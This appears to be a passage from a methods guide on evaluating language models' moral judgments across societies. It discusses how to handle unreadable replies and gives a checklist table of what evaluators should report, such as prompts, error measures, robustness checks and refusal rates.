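The evaluator should also report the share of unusable replies for each kind of question. *EvalMORAAL* counted a reply without a readable number as 0, the middle of the scale, which makes a model that often fails to give one look moderate. Leaving such replies out can be misleading too. One of Wang's Llama runs gave usable answers only 76% of the time, and the failures were concentrated on the longer scales, where the models otherwise did best.

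### What to report

| Part of the test | What to state |
|---|---|
| Task | Whether the model estimated a society's judgment, gave its own or advised a user |
| Acts | The cut-offs for each kind of case, when the evaluator fixed them, and how many acts fell into each group |
| People | How researchers recruited them, the year, the number per act and society, and the treatment of "don't know" |
| Model | The exact version, reasoning setting and temperature, and the number of answers averaged |
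| Prompt | The full text, including the words at each end of the scale |
| Clear-harm cases | Mean absolute error, level offset and a list of large misses, with results for acts that everyone accepts |
| Contested cases | The share of people on each side in each society, and a score for the full distribution |
| Culturally variable cases | Cross-society correlation, compression ratio and error for each act, with the number of undefined results |
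| Pooled correlation | Only beside the score of the act-average baseline |
| Noise | The ceiling for each kind of case, and results before and after correction |
| Human comparison | Whether people gave their own view or predicted the average, and for which society |
| Robustness | Results for reversed answer orders, other scales and other wordings, compared with the difference between identical runs |
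| Uncertainty | Intervals that treat related acts as a group |
| Failures | The share of refusals and unreadable replies, by act and society |
| Records | The plan filed in advance, any departures from it, and every raw reply |
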